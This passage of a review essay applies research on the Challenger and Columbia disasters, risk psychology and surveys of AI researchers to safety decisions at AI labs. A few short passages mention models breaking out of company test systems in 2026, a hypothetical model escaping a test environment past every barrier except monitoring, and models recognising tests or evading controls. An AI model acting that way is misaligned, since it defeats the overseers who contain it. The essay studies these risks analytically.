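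Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague went over their evidence again and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior manager, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund changed his recommendation. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," he told the Presidential Commission. In every earlier review, Thiokol had needed to prove that it was ready, and Lund said he noticed the reversal only days later.

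The evidence about cold was inconclusive, so the decision depended on which side had to prove its case. Boisjoly could not quantify the risk he feared, and someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F. That comparison left out the flights without damage. In the commission's list of all the flights, all four that launched with joints below 65°F had damage, whereas nearly half of the warmer flights had none. A better chart might have stopped the launch even with the same managers and culture, so poor data analysis is a partial alternative to any cultural explanation.

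When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed with Thiokol's new recommendation. Nobody spoke. Boisjoly testified that he had already done all he could and accepted management's right to decide. Half an hour later, Mulloy warned the shuttle programme manager that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes because of bad weather at sea, but he did not mention the argument about the O-rings. He believed that the argument was a matter for his own level of management and had been resolved there.

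The witnesses disagreed about how much pressure there had been. Boisjoly felt a great deal, Hardy insisted that anyone had been free to speak, and Mason said the "appalled" remark had made little difference to him. All of them testified after seven people had died, and each had a reputation to protect.

### Normalisation of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the managers who approved the space shuttle's launch had made a disastrous mistake without misconduct, although many people had concluded that they knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. She called the process behind the mistake the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to treat repeated warning signs as acceptable because nothing has yet gone badly wrong.

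In Vaughan's account, engineers repeatedly found a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, accepted the risk and launched. The risk accepted in one review became the standard for the next, so the limit could move a long way in small steps. "They continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk," she said in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*.

*System Effects*, Vaughan's later chapter on both shuttle accidents, explains why the warnings failed to alarm people. Some were mixed, because a clean flight might follow one with damage and lead engineers to believe they had fixed the fault. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed unlikely to recur. For instance, Thiokol blamed the damage of January 1985 partly on the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Eventually the warnings became routine. By 1985 the rings came back damaged from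 almost every flight, and the damage looked like a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted.

Two further conditions kept the cycle going. One was what Vaughan called a culture of production, in which NASA had come to value cost and schedule alongside technical quality because Congress decided its budget every year. The other was structural secrecy, in which the organisation's layers and specialisms hid the seriousness of a problem from the people meant to check it. Senior reviewers depended on the booster team's own analysis, so their approval mostly repeated the team's conclusion. Staff who had followed every rule believed they had done everything possible for safety.

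Vaughan rejected individual wrongdoing as the explanation, partly because the managers followed the rules and stopped flights for faults they recognised as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct. She also wrote that everyone at the agency knew about the O-rings, which goes too far. The commission quotes the chief of the astronaut office calling the joint "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about", and it found that Mulloy's superiors in the launch chain were unaware of the launch restriction. Her wider point still holds, because the erosion came up twice in top-level reviews, each time with an assurance that it was acceptable.

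The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan had used culture to explain what was really an exercise of power. The night before the launch, managers overruled engineers who had not normalised anything. One of them, Boisjoly, had written six months earlier of his "honest and very real fear" of a catastrophe. Vaughan's account explains why the managers felt entitled to overrule him, and Perrow's explains why they were able to. Boisjoly's fear was well founded, but it changed nothing because only numbers were accepted as evidence at the meeting. An AI company that hired more worried people would have the same problem if its reviews gave them no way to act on worry they couldn't quantify.

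Hindsight makes it easy to over-diagnose normalisation of deviance. NASA flew with many anomalies, most of which never killed anyone, and researchers study the two that did. The concept is useful before an accident only if observers can recognise the process without knowing the outcome. They could ask whether engineers changed a safety limit because they understood the anomaly's cause better or only because the last flight returned safely. Outsiders could ask the same of an AI company that revises a capability threshold, if the company publishes the old threshold, the new one and its reasons for the change.

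### Columbia

NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in February 2003, when it broke up on its return after a piece of insulating foam had struck the wing during launch. Foam had damaged shuttles since the first flight in 1981. Days after the accident, the programme's manager held up a piece of foam and said, "We were comfortable with it." NASA had classed foam damage as a maintenance problem.

The *Columbia* accident is a fair test of Vaughan's argument, because NASA had treated *Challenger* as a failure of individuals. The managers responsible for the flawed decisions moved to other jobs or retired early. NASA also set up a database of anomalies, gave astronauts a part in launch decisions and created a new safety office. Seventeen years later, different people made much the same mistake. The new office had never received the direct authority that the commission asked for, and the safety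 staff at each space centre still got their funding from the programmes they oversaw. Budgets fell again, and NASA had a new schedule to meet for the International Space Station.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) blamed the accident on NASA's history, budgets and culture as well as the foam strike. It had "no confidence" that other corrective actions would make the shuttle safer without changes to the organisation, and it predicted that NASA would resist those changes internally. Warwick reported in *FlightGlobal* that the board also doubted that renewed vigilance after an accident could keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years.

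The board's agreement with Vaughan isn't independent confirmation, since she worked on its staff and wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents. She also acknowledged that investigators looking back from a disaster overlook the accidents that NASA's reforms may have prevented. An important difference between the cases is that worried engineers wrote a series of memos about the O-rings, while Vaughan found no such memos about foam before *Columbia*'s last flight. The foam danger had seemed ordinary from the start, so NASA had little dissent to suppress until engineers asked for pictures of the damaged wing during the flight.

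NASA then sought a contractor to change its culture. It gave bidders about three weeks to propose a cultural analysis, extended the deadline by ten days, and wanted the culture transformed within 36 months. Vaughan pointed out that these deadlines imposed the same production pressure the board had criticised. Only 40 per cent of staff answered the winning contractor's survey, and she doubted that any survey of insiders could reveal what they no longer notice. The same doubt applies to staff surveys at AI companies.

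### Whether bad news travels

Ron Westrum, another sociologist, classified organisations by what they do with information. In *A Typology of Organisational Cultures* (2004), he described three types. A pathological organisation runs on personal power, so people hoard information and punish whoever brings bad news. In a bureaucratic one, departments protect their territory and news travels only through proper channels. People in a generative organisation care most about the mission, look for bad news and train others to deliver it.

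NASA on the eve of the launch looks bureaucratic in Westrum's terms. Nobody punished the engineers during the call, but Mulloy did not pass the news further up because he thought it belonged at his level. Westrum built his typology from cases and did not test it in a sample. Nicole Forsgren and colleagues later turned it into a questionnaire for software teams and found that teams with generative cultures reported better performance. However, the same people rated both the culture and the performance, and delivering software quickly is different from delivering it safely.

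Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, looked at what makes individuals speak up. In a study of eight hospital units in the 1990s, she expected the best-run teams to make the fewest medication errors but found that they recorded more. She proposed that nurses on those teams felt able to report mistakes that nurses elsewhere hid. She called this psychological safety, a shared belief that a team is safe for taking interpersonal risks such as admitting an error. In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from mistakes, and teams that did more of this learning tended to perform better. Because she compared existing teams, her studies can't rule out that good performance also makes people feel safe.

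The hospital result is relevant to AI incident reports. A company whose staff report few near misses may be careful, or its staff may be afraid to report them. Comparing two companies' incident counts is therefore of little use without some check on how many events each count leaves out, such as a search of the logs by outsiders.

Studies of employee silence suggest that people keep quiet even when no one has threatened them. In a study published in 2003, Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, most of whom recalled not raising an important concern with a superior. The most common reason was fear of being seen as troublemakers. James Detert and Edmondson found in 2011 that employees carry unwritten rules from job to job, such as not embarrassing the boss in public and not raising a problem without solid data. Boisjoly would have kept quiet if he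 had followed the second rule. These rules also limit what a new manager can achieve by inviting dissent, because staff may have learned them from someone else.

This research relies heavily on people's own accounts of staying silent, and most of it concerns ordinary workplaces. It shows that companies miss warnings that their employees could give them, but it offers little evidence that hearing those warnings would change companies' decisions. NASA heard Boisjoly's warning and launched anyway.

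### Are some accidents unavoidable?

Perrow doubted that better communication could prevent every disaster. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets small failures combine in ways the operators cannot foresee or quickly understand, and tight coupling means that one step follows another too fast for anyone to intervene. An extra safety device may make matters worse by adding new interactions. Perrow concluded that society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power, rather than trust anyone to run them well. The *Challenger* disaster was not the kind of accident he described, because a single known part failed and engineers had foreseen it.

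Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley studied organisations that ran dangerous systems with few disasters. They found that on American aircraft carriers, authority passed to whoever knew most about the immediate problem, and the most junior sailor on deck could halt a landing. Later writers called such places high-reliability organisations and said they had a "preoccupation with failure", a habit of treating every small irregularity as evidence about the whole system.

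Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) write in *Unsafe at any AUC* that both camps agree accidents emerge from complexity but disagree about whether added controls help or only add complexity. Kroll and colleagues side with the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that a control helps if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model. Redesigning the system to eliminate the hazard is better still, because it also removes complexity.

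The two views are hard to test because each can explain almost any safety record. If an organisation has an accident, supporters of the high-reliability view can say it had stopped being highly reliable, and if it has none for thirty years, Perrow can say it has been lucky. The political scientist Scott Sagan tried to avoid this problem in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by studying near misses with American nuclear weapons. An outstanding safety record had at first made the high-reliability view look stronger, but he found a series of close calls that fitted Perrow's view better, including some in which safety devices had contributed to the danger. His evidence comes from one unusually secretive system and doesn't show how many accidents good practice prevented.

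A better test would score many comparable sites on complexity, coupling and safety practice before anyone knew their records, and count near misses in the same way at each. If near-miss rates at equally complex sites varied widely with safety practice, that would support the high-reliability researchers. The results would support Perrow if the rates followed complexity and coupling whatever the staff did, or rose when sites added safeguards. No one has such data for frontier laboratories, which are few and don't count near misses in a common way. If Perrow is right, better culture at these laboratories would be a poor substitute for building simpler systems, or for not building some at all.

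### Applying the lessons to AI

Kroll and colleagues named their article after *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on the car industry. They argue that the conditions that preceded past disasters are widespread in information technology, including weak internal controls, permanent rush and cultures of "no bad news".

Their example of "no bad news" is Silicon Valley Bank. Its risk staff ran a test that showed the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates. The bank then changed the assumptions in its model and collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates had risen. Their example of permanent rush is Chernobyl, where a safety test was delayed into the night because factories needed power to meet their quotas. They find the same haste in talk of an AI race and in rapid product cycles. They also list safety reviews that lack a veto, such as the one by OpenAI's advisory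 panel.

These comparisons are useful for suggesting what to look for, but they are weak evidence of how common the problems are in frontier laboratories. Kroll and colleagues did not measure any laboratory's culture, and they chose cases that ended badly, whereas many companies rush and dislike bad news without causing a disaster.

Their warning about remedies has more support. Citing the sociologist Susan Silbey, they caution against treating culture as something to install, like an operating system. NASA made this mistake with its 36-month contract. Appointing an official critic can fail in the same way. Experiments on teams have found that a devil's advocate has little effect when colleagues know the dissent is part of a procedure. They write that culture can make it acceptable for a junior engineer to object, but that the objection prevails only if the organisation has decided in advance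 to treat it as decisive.

Kroll and colleagues found a working example in technology companies, where engineers who keep large websites running use an "error budget", a limit on failures that managers agree beforehand. Once a service exceeds it, the team delays new features. Leaders can override the rule, but they must explain why in a written review. The if-then commitments in AI safety frameworks have a similar form. However, a company loses customers when its website fails, so it has its own reasons to keep to an error budget. Kroll and colleagues think that pressure must come from outside regulation where safety conflicts with a company's interests.

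They also reject framing the problem as "existential risk", the idea that future AI could destroy humanity. They think this framing draws attention away from the harm existing systems already do, and that it comes from a community with a narrow set of technical solutions. When a complex system behaves surprisingly, they see no need to infer a new kind of capability.

This rejection doesn't follow from the rest of their argument. Safety engineers begin by defining the losses they want to avoid, and these can include losses that have never happened. In 1975, four years before Three Mile Island, American researchers published a study of the risk of reactor meltdowns. AI models may also differ from earlier hazards in ways that affect which safety methods work. Unlike an O-ring, a model might recognise a test and behave differently, or find a way round a control that its designers thought secure.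 Kroll and colleagues leave open whether Leveson's methods will need to change for systems that learn from data.

The break-ins of 2026 partly support each side. They were real, so concern about models escaping control no longer rests only on hypothetical inventions. But they happened during tests that companies designed, in computer systems that companies were supposed to have sealed off, and accident researchers know how to examine such arrangements.

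David Manheim, who works on AI risk and policy, takes the larger dangers seriously and also wants the industry to build a safety culture. In a 2023 preprint, he argued that most safety measures become box-ticking if people don't care about safety, much as carmakers cheated on emissions tests. Audits and standards help people who do care act on that concern, and shared norms make careless companies easier to spot.

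He doubted that AI companies could simply copy the safety culture of aviation or nuclear power. Such a culture usually depends on agreement about the risks, which AI researchers lack. It also depends on people facing the danger regularly or suffering from it themselves, as pilots do, whereas most harm from AI is rare, lies in the future or falls on others. Checklists and drills remind people in other industries about safety, but they suit known dangers. AI companies also inherited their habits from universities, where few researchers consider what their work might do, and from start-ups that prize speed.

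Manheim wrote that airlines and nuclear operators stop everything when they find a safety problem, and that AI companies did not give safety that priority. The pauses of 2026 weaken his claim somewhat, although NASA also stopped flying for more than two and a half years after *Challenger*. He proposed that AI companies make up for the missing routine by deliberately looking for future failures through risk analysis, outside audits and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to expose its faults. He thought audits work best in companies that already put safety first, but that they might help sooner by making it common knowledge which companies don't put safety first.

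## Experiments on emotion, self-interest and risk judgement

Accident investigators study a decision after the disaster, so they can't rerun it with calmer engineers or with a contractor who had nothing to lose. Psychologists and economists can make that kind of comparison in experiments, although usually with students and small sums of money. Their experiments provide better evidence than any case history does that feelings and interests can change a person's risk judgement.

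### Liking a technology makes it seem safer

The riskier people think a technology is, the less useful they tend to think it is. The opposite would make more sense, because few societies tolerate a very dangerous activity that does them no good. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, attributed this pattern to a mental shortcut in which people judge both a technology's risks and its benefits by their "affect", a quick feeling that it is good or bad. A person who likes nuclear power will therefore rate it as both safer and more useful.

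In one experiment, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and nuclear power plants. About half had only five seconds or so for each rating, on the theory that people in a hurry rely more on feelings. Their risk and benefit ratings had an average correlation of −0.45, compared with −0.33 for students without a time limit. (A correlation of −1 would mean that one rating always fell at a constant rate as the other rose.) The difference was in the predicted direction but only borderline significant, even on a lenient one-tailed test.

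In another experiment, the researchers tried to change people's opinions directly. They asked 213 students in Oregon (219 in another passage of the paper) to rate nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. The students then read a short text about only the risks or only the benefits of each, and rated all three again. Those who read that nuclear power has a good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not discuss benefits.

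Many students didn't respond this way. The texts moved the intended rating in the intended direction only half of the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45 per cent of cases, stayed the same in 31 per cent and moved in the opposite direction in 23 per cent. However, two well-powered replication studies with a stricter analysis, reported in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, again found a strong negative relationship between judged risks and judged benefits.

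The role of feeling is less certain than the pattern itself. Finucane and colleagues inferred the students' feelings from their ratings and acknowledged that they had not ruled out reasoning as an explanation. For instance, a student might have inferred from the government's close supervision of nuclear plants that the country needed them.

If the affect heuristic operates in safety decisions, a single feeling could influence a reviewer's estimates of both the danger and the loss from waiting. Ben, the invented reviewer, voted to wait because he estimated the risk at 3 per cent, above his dividing line of 2.5 per cent. Suppose an impressive demonstration makes him more enthusiastic about the model but tells him nothing about its dangers. He lowers his risk estimate to 2.7 per cent. He also raises his estimate of the loss from delay from 1 unit to 1.1, which moves his dividing line to 2.75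 per cent. Neither change alone would have altered his vote, but together they lead him to vote for release. A company could guard against this by having different people estimate the danger and the loss from waiting.

### Experts and their employers

The same effect appears among toxicologists, who assess the danger of chemicals for a living. *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) describes a survey of 97 members of the British Toxicological Society. They quickly rated how good or bad each of 30 substances seemed, including benzene, aspirin and second-hand smoke, and then judged the risk from an exposure less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. Even at doses so low that one might expect almost every substance to get the same low rating, 95 of the 97 tended to give higher risk ratings to the substances they disliked. The median correlation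 between liking and judged risk was −0.50.

Some of that correlation may be reasonable. A toxicologist who knows that benzene causes cancer may dislike it for that reason, and may also doubt that any dose is completely safe. But the survey suggests that expertise doesn't stop people from making risk judgements that match their feelings.

Paul Slovic, Nancy Kraus and Torbjörn Malmfors had earlier surveyed American toxicologists and members of the public. The toxicologists saw much less danger in chemicals than the public did. Toxicologists in industry also considered chemicals more benign than those in universities and government did, a difference Slovic later called affiliation bias.

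Calling the difference "bias" claims more than the survey can show. Toxicologists with different views of risk may have chosen different employers, which could explain the difference as well as an employer's influence could. Industry toxicologists may also know more about how factories handle their products. A survey comparing AI researchers at companies with those in academia would have the same problem. To separate the effect of an interest from the traits of the people who acquire it, a researcher has to assign the interest at random.

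### Reading the same file from different sides

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues tested how self-interest affects judgement in an experiment published in 1995. They gave 94 pairs of students 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other played the driver, and both knew they had the same testimony. Each student first guessed privately what the judge had awarded, and could earn a bonus for a close guess, which gave them a reason not to exaggerate. The pairs then bargained over a settlement for small amounts of real money.

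Half of the pairs learned their roles before they read the testimony. In those pairs, the students playing the motorcyclist expected the judge to award about $18,600 more than their opponents did, and 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle. The other pairs learned their roles after reading the testimony. The gap between their guesses was about $6,900, and 6 per cent failed to settle. All the pairs had the same evidence and incentives by the time they bargained, so the larger gap probably arose while the students were reading.

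Psychologists call this self-serving bias, a form of motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence so that it supports a conclusion they already want. The students weren't lying, since they lost money by guessing badly. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has described a similar bias in his own thinking about the dangers of AI.

More information may not reduce self-serving bias. In *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), pairs of students negotiated a simulated labour dispute in which a strike cost both sides money. The more their ideas of a fair outcome favoured their own side, the longer their strikes lasted. Background information about the dispute made the bias worse, presumably because it gave each side more material to choose from. A system card of several hundred pages might likewise give both supporters and critics of a release plenty of material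 to support their own position.

Staff at a frontier laboratory already have a stake in their company's success when they see test results. The company can't change that, but it could hide which results are its own. Reviewers could receive test files from several companies' models with the names removed, and judge which models had crossed a threshold. If they judged the same file more strictly when they believed it came from a rival, the difference would be a measure of the company's self-serving bias.

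### Success after a warning

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied another reason for misplaced confidence, which Vaughan had noticed at NASA. A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but by chance did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley proposed that people learn little from near misses because they count them as successes.

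The participants included students as well as NASA staff and contractors. In one experiment, they judged a fictional manager who was short of time and had skipped a review and not investigated a possible design flaw before launching an unmanned spacecraft. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions of the story, but the outcomes differed. In the first, the mission went well. In the second, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because it happened to be facing the right way. In the third, it was facing the wrong way and was lost. Participants thought much less of the manager who lost the spacecraft, but they rated the lucky manager about as highly as the one whose mission had no problem.

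In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley had participants operate a simulated Mars rover and decide whether to drive it in dangerous weather. Everyone saw the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group felt less at risk and made riskier choices. It would have been reasonable for the near misses to change their judgement slightly, but people may read too much into a few safe journeys, as NASA did before *Challenger*.

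Near misses can also make people more careful. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) asked people to make decisions about hurricanes and about an oil rig in a storm's path. People who saw an earlier escape as a disaster that did not occur took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost occurred took more. The wording of an incident report could therefore affect the next decision. If a model trying to leave a test environment got past every barrier except monitoring, a company could accurately report either that monitoring caught it or that every other barrier failed, and readers would probably draw different conclusions from the two reports.

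Dillon and Tinsley later worked with Peter Madsen and others to find out whether managers can counteract the problem by stressing safety. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that they used a database of in-flight anomalies on unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010, and found that NASA was better at recognising near misses when its leaders emphasised the importance of a project and of safety. The researchers added that leaders must back up their words, because employees notice what managers really care about. This evidence is observational, however. NASA's leaders may have talked more about safety when they were also spending more on it or had recently lost a spacecraft, and either could have made engineers more alert.

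### From students to chief executives

Most participants in these experiments spent an hour or two on an unfamiliar task. The leaders of a frontier laboratory know far more about their subject, can take weeks over a decision and have colleagues who may correct them, all of which should reduce bias. But they also have fortunes and reputations at stake, and many have publicly argued one side of the question for years, which might increase bias.

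Higher stakes alone don't seem to make people think more clearly. In a study published in 2023, Benjamin Enke and colleagues offered students in Nairobi more than a month's income for correct answers to standard problems that reveal errors in reasoning. The students took about 40 per cent longer than for small rewards, but their answers improved little or not at all. The problems didn't involve the students' own interests, so the result does not directly cover self-serving bias.

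Babcock, Loewenstein and Xianghong Wang asked the presidents of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania to list the nearby districts most comparable with their own. Negotiators use such comparisons to argue about pay. On average, salaries were 2.4 per cent higher in the districts the unions listed than in those the boards listed. Strikes were more likely in districts where the two lists differed more. These professional negotiators therefore had the same bias as the students, in negotiations that mattered to them.

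Their disagreement was proportionally much smaller than the students', perhaps because salaries are public record while a judge's award has to be guessed. If so, self-serving bias grows as the evidence becomes more ambiguous. Estimating how much a model would help a novice build a weapon is more like guessing a judge's award than looking up a salary, which is a reason to expect sizeable effects on AI companies' safety decisions. However, nobody has run the equivalent study in a laboratory's review panel.

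### Accountability and other remedies

An obvious remedy for biased judgement is to make people explain themselves to someone. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on accountability in 1999 and found that it often fails and sometimes makes judgement worse. It is most likely to encourage self-critical thinking if people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience

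- whose own views they don't know
- that cares about accuracy
- that is interested in how they reached the judgement rather than in a particular result
- that is reasonably well informed
- that has a legitimate reason to ask.

Each condition prevents an easier way of satisfying the audience. People who know what the audience thinks can simply agree with it, and those who have already committed to a position look for arguments to defend it.

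In an experiment that Tetlock published in 1983, the effect of having to justify a verdict clearly depended on when participants learned they would have to do so. Participants read evidence from a murder trial, and those who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first. The order made no difference to participants who knew before reading that they would have to explain themselves. Those who found out only after reading were as susceptible to the order as those who never had to explain themselves.

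Some arrangements at AI companies meet these conditions poorly. The members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group answer to leaders who appointed them and whose views they probably know, so they have a reason to anticipate those views. METR's reviewers are well informed and care about accuracy, but they read Anthropic's risk report after the company had reached its conclusions, when its staff had something to defend. The review would be more likely to improve the company's thinking if staff knew, before they saw any test results, that an outside expert would question them about their reasoning.

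Babcock's team used the motorcycle case to test ways of reducing self-serving bias. Teaching students about the bias did not reduce it, and they came to expect it from their opponents but not from themselves. Asking students to list the weaknesses in their own side's case worked better (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1998). The gap between the two sides' predictions fell from about $21,800 to about $4,700, and the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35 to 4 per cent. The result comes from only 49 pairs of students, but a laboratory could try the exercise with little effort by requiring the team that wants to release a model to write down the best reasons to distrust its safety tests.

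### People worried and unworried about AI

Tetlock also took part in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues for the Forecasting Research Institute, which examined why informed people disagree about AI. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what divides them, and it ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven participants, including AI safety researchers, were "concerned" about AI. The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, and two AI experts.

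Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. They read background material, debated online and held video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours, and the median concerned participant for 31 hours.

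| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The concerned group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. The discussions accounted for little of this change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. Some sceptics raised their estimates and others lowered theirs.

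Rosenberg and colleagues found little evidence that the groups had misunderstood each other, since both could summarise the opposing arguments well. The groups did not mainly disagree about the next few years either. Participants searched for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that a model could copy itself, obtain resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

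Much of the disagreement was about speed. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group gave a 40 per cent chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30 per cent. The sceptics began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group reasoned from the many species that died out after humans arrived.

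These starting points could be attitudes in the sense used here, or ordinary differences in how people reason about unprecedented events. Nobody measured the participants' feelings, so the project's results don't show which. Each group said it would learn a great deal from seeing whether its own peers changed their minds, which suggests social influence. Rosenberg and colleagues thought participants were more likely to be trusting their peers to notice important evidence than conforming.

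The researchers had chosen participants who disagreed strongly and could explain why, and such people may be unusually hard to persuade. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned participants. The study had no comparison group that went without the discussions. The lack of agreement is also fairly normal for this kind of exercise. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had tried such collaboration, about 34 per cent reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24 per cent reported no change and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer.

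The gap between the two groups' estimates may matter less for safety decisions than its size suggests. Several sceptics considered their own estimates alarmingly high, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." If a reviewer considered a catastrophe 10,000 times worse than a delay, and delay would prevent it, delay would be justified at any risk above 0.01 per cent. Both groups' median estimates are above that threshold, although they cover all AI until 2100 rather than one model. People with very different emotional stances could therefore vote the same way on the largest dangers and disagree about smaller ones.

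The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory. Models broke into outside computer systems in 2026, so the researchers could now test this prediction by asking the same 22 people for new estimates.

### A race between two players

Competition is the main alternative to attitudes as an explanation of safety decisions, and researchers have begun to study it in experiments too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people recruited online played rival companies. The main analysis covers 338 participants. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and usually paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after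 that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. The maximum risk, for a player who chose Unsafe every time, was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the version of the game. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback.

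Both of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent. Their willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe in the race. This second result suggests that replacing bold players with cautious ones would have changed little, although a single choice between gambles is a crude measure of a person's attitude to risk.

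The strongest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was imitation. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The paper takes its title from the idea that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe, but the evidence for this is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but this association was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimates point slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers acknowledged that these analyses were exploratory and do not establish cause and effect.

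Players chose Unsafe more often, 64 per cent of the time, when the maximum risk was only 10 per cent. The researchers added that version later, and 69 per cent of its players were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the version with a 60 per cent maximum risk. The difference in choices shrank and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for nationality and other characteristics and left out the first round.

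Many Unsafe choices were also good strategy. If a race lasts nine rounds and the opponent always chooses Safe, a player who does the same ties and earns 59 units. A player who chooses Unsafe in one round wins outright and earns 110.4 units. Even in the riskiest version of the game, the chance of losing those units is only 10 per cent, which leaves an expected payoff of 99.4. Choosing Unsafe in this game is therefore poor evidence of recklessness or fear.

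Every participant had a rival, so there is no comparison group of people without one. The experiment is consistent with the theory that competition makes companies less safe, but it did not test that theory. A setback also harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas most of the people an unsafe AI model might hurt have no part in the decision to release it. Experimenters could get closer to that decision by having some participants develop the technology alone and by making setbacks harm a third person who has no say in the choices.

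## Surveys of what AI researchers believe

Few of the people in these experiments had ever built an AI model, but surveys can reach thousands of people who have. Surveys record researchers' stated attitudes and their judgements of how dangerous AI is. The answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded, and most of the people invited never reply.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of its third survey. In October 2023 the survey team emailed people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022, and offered them $50 to take part. The team received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a rate of 15 per cent.

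The researchers randomly assigned respondents different versions of some questions to find out how much wording mattered. Three versions asked for the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" but differed in the cause or the time limit.

| Cause and time limit | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
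| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Researchers gave extinction from losing control of AI a higher probability than extinction from AI advances in general, as they had in 2022. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction. Perhaps a specific mechanism made the disaster easier to picture. In another question, respondents had to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task, and divide 100 per cent among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. They gave extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, a mean of only 9 per cent.

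Wording affected the dates even more. Grace and colleagues defined "high-level machine intelligence" as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave it a 50 per cent chance by 2047. When they asked about machines that could do every occupation, the forecast reached 50 per cent only in 2116. The two dates should be close, since occupations consist of tasks. Respondents also put high-level machine intelligence about 17 years away when asked to name a year for a given probability, and about 34 years away when asked to name a probability for a given year.

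Researchers whose answers can halve or double when a question is rephrased probably don't have a precise estimate in mind. A laboratory that polls its own staff about a capability threshold has the same problem.

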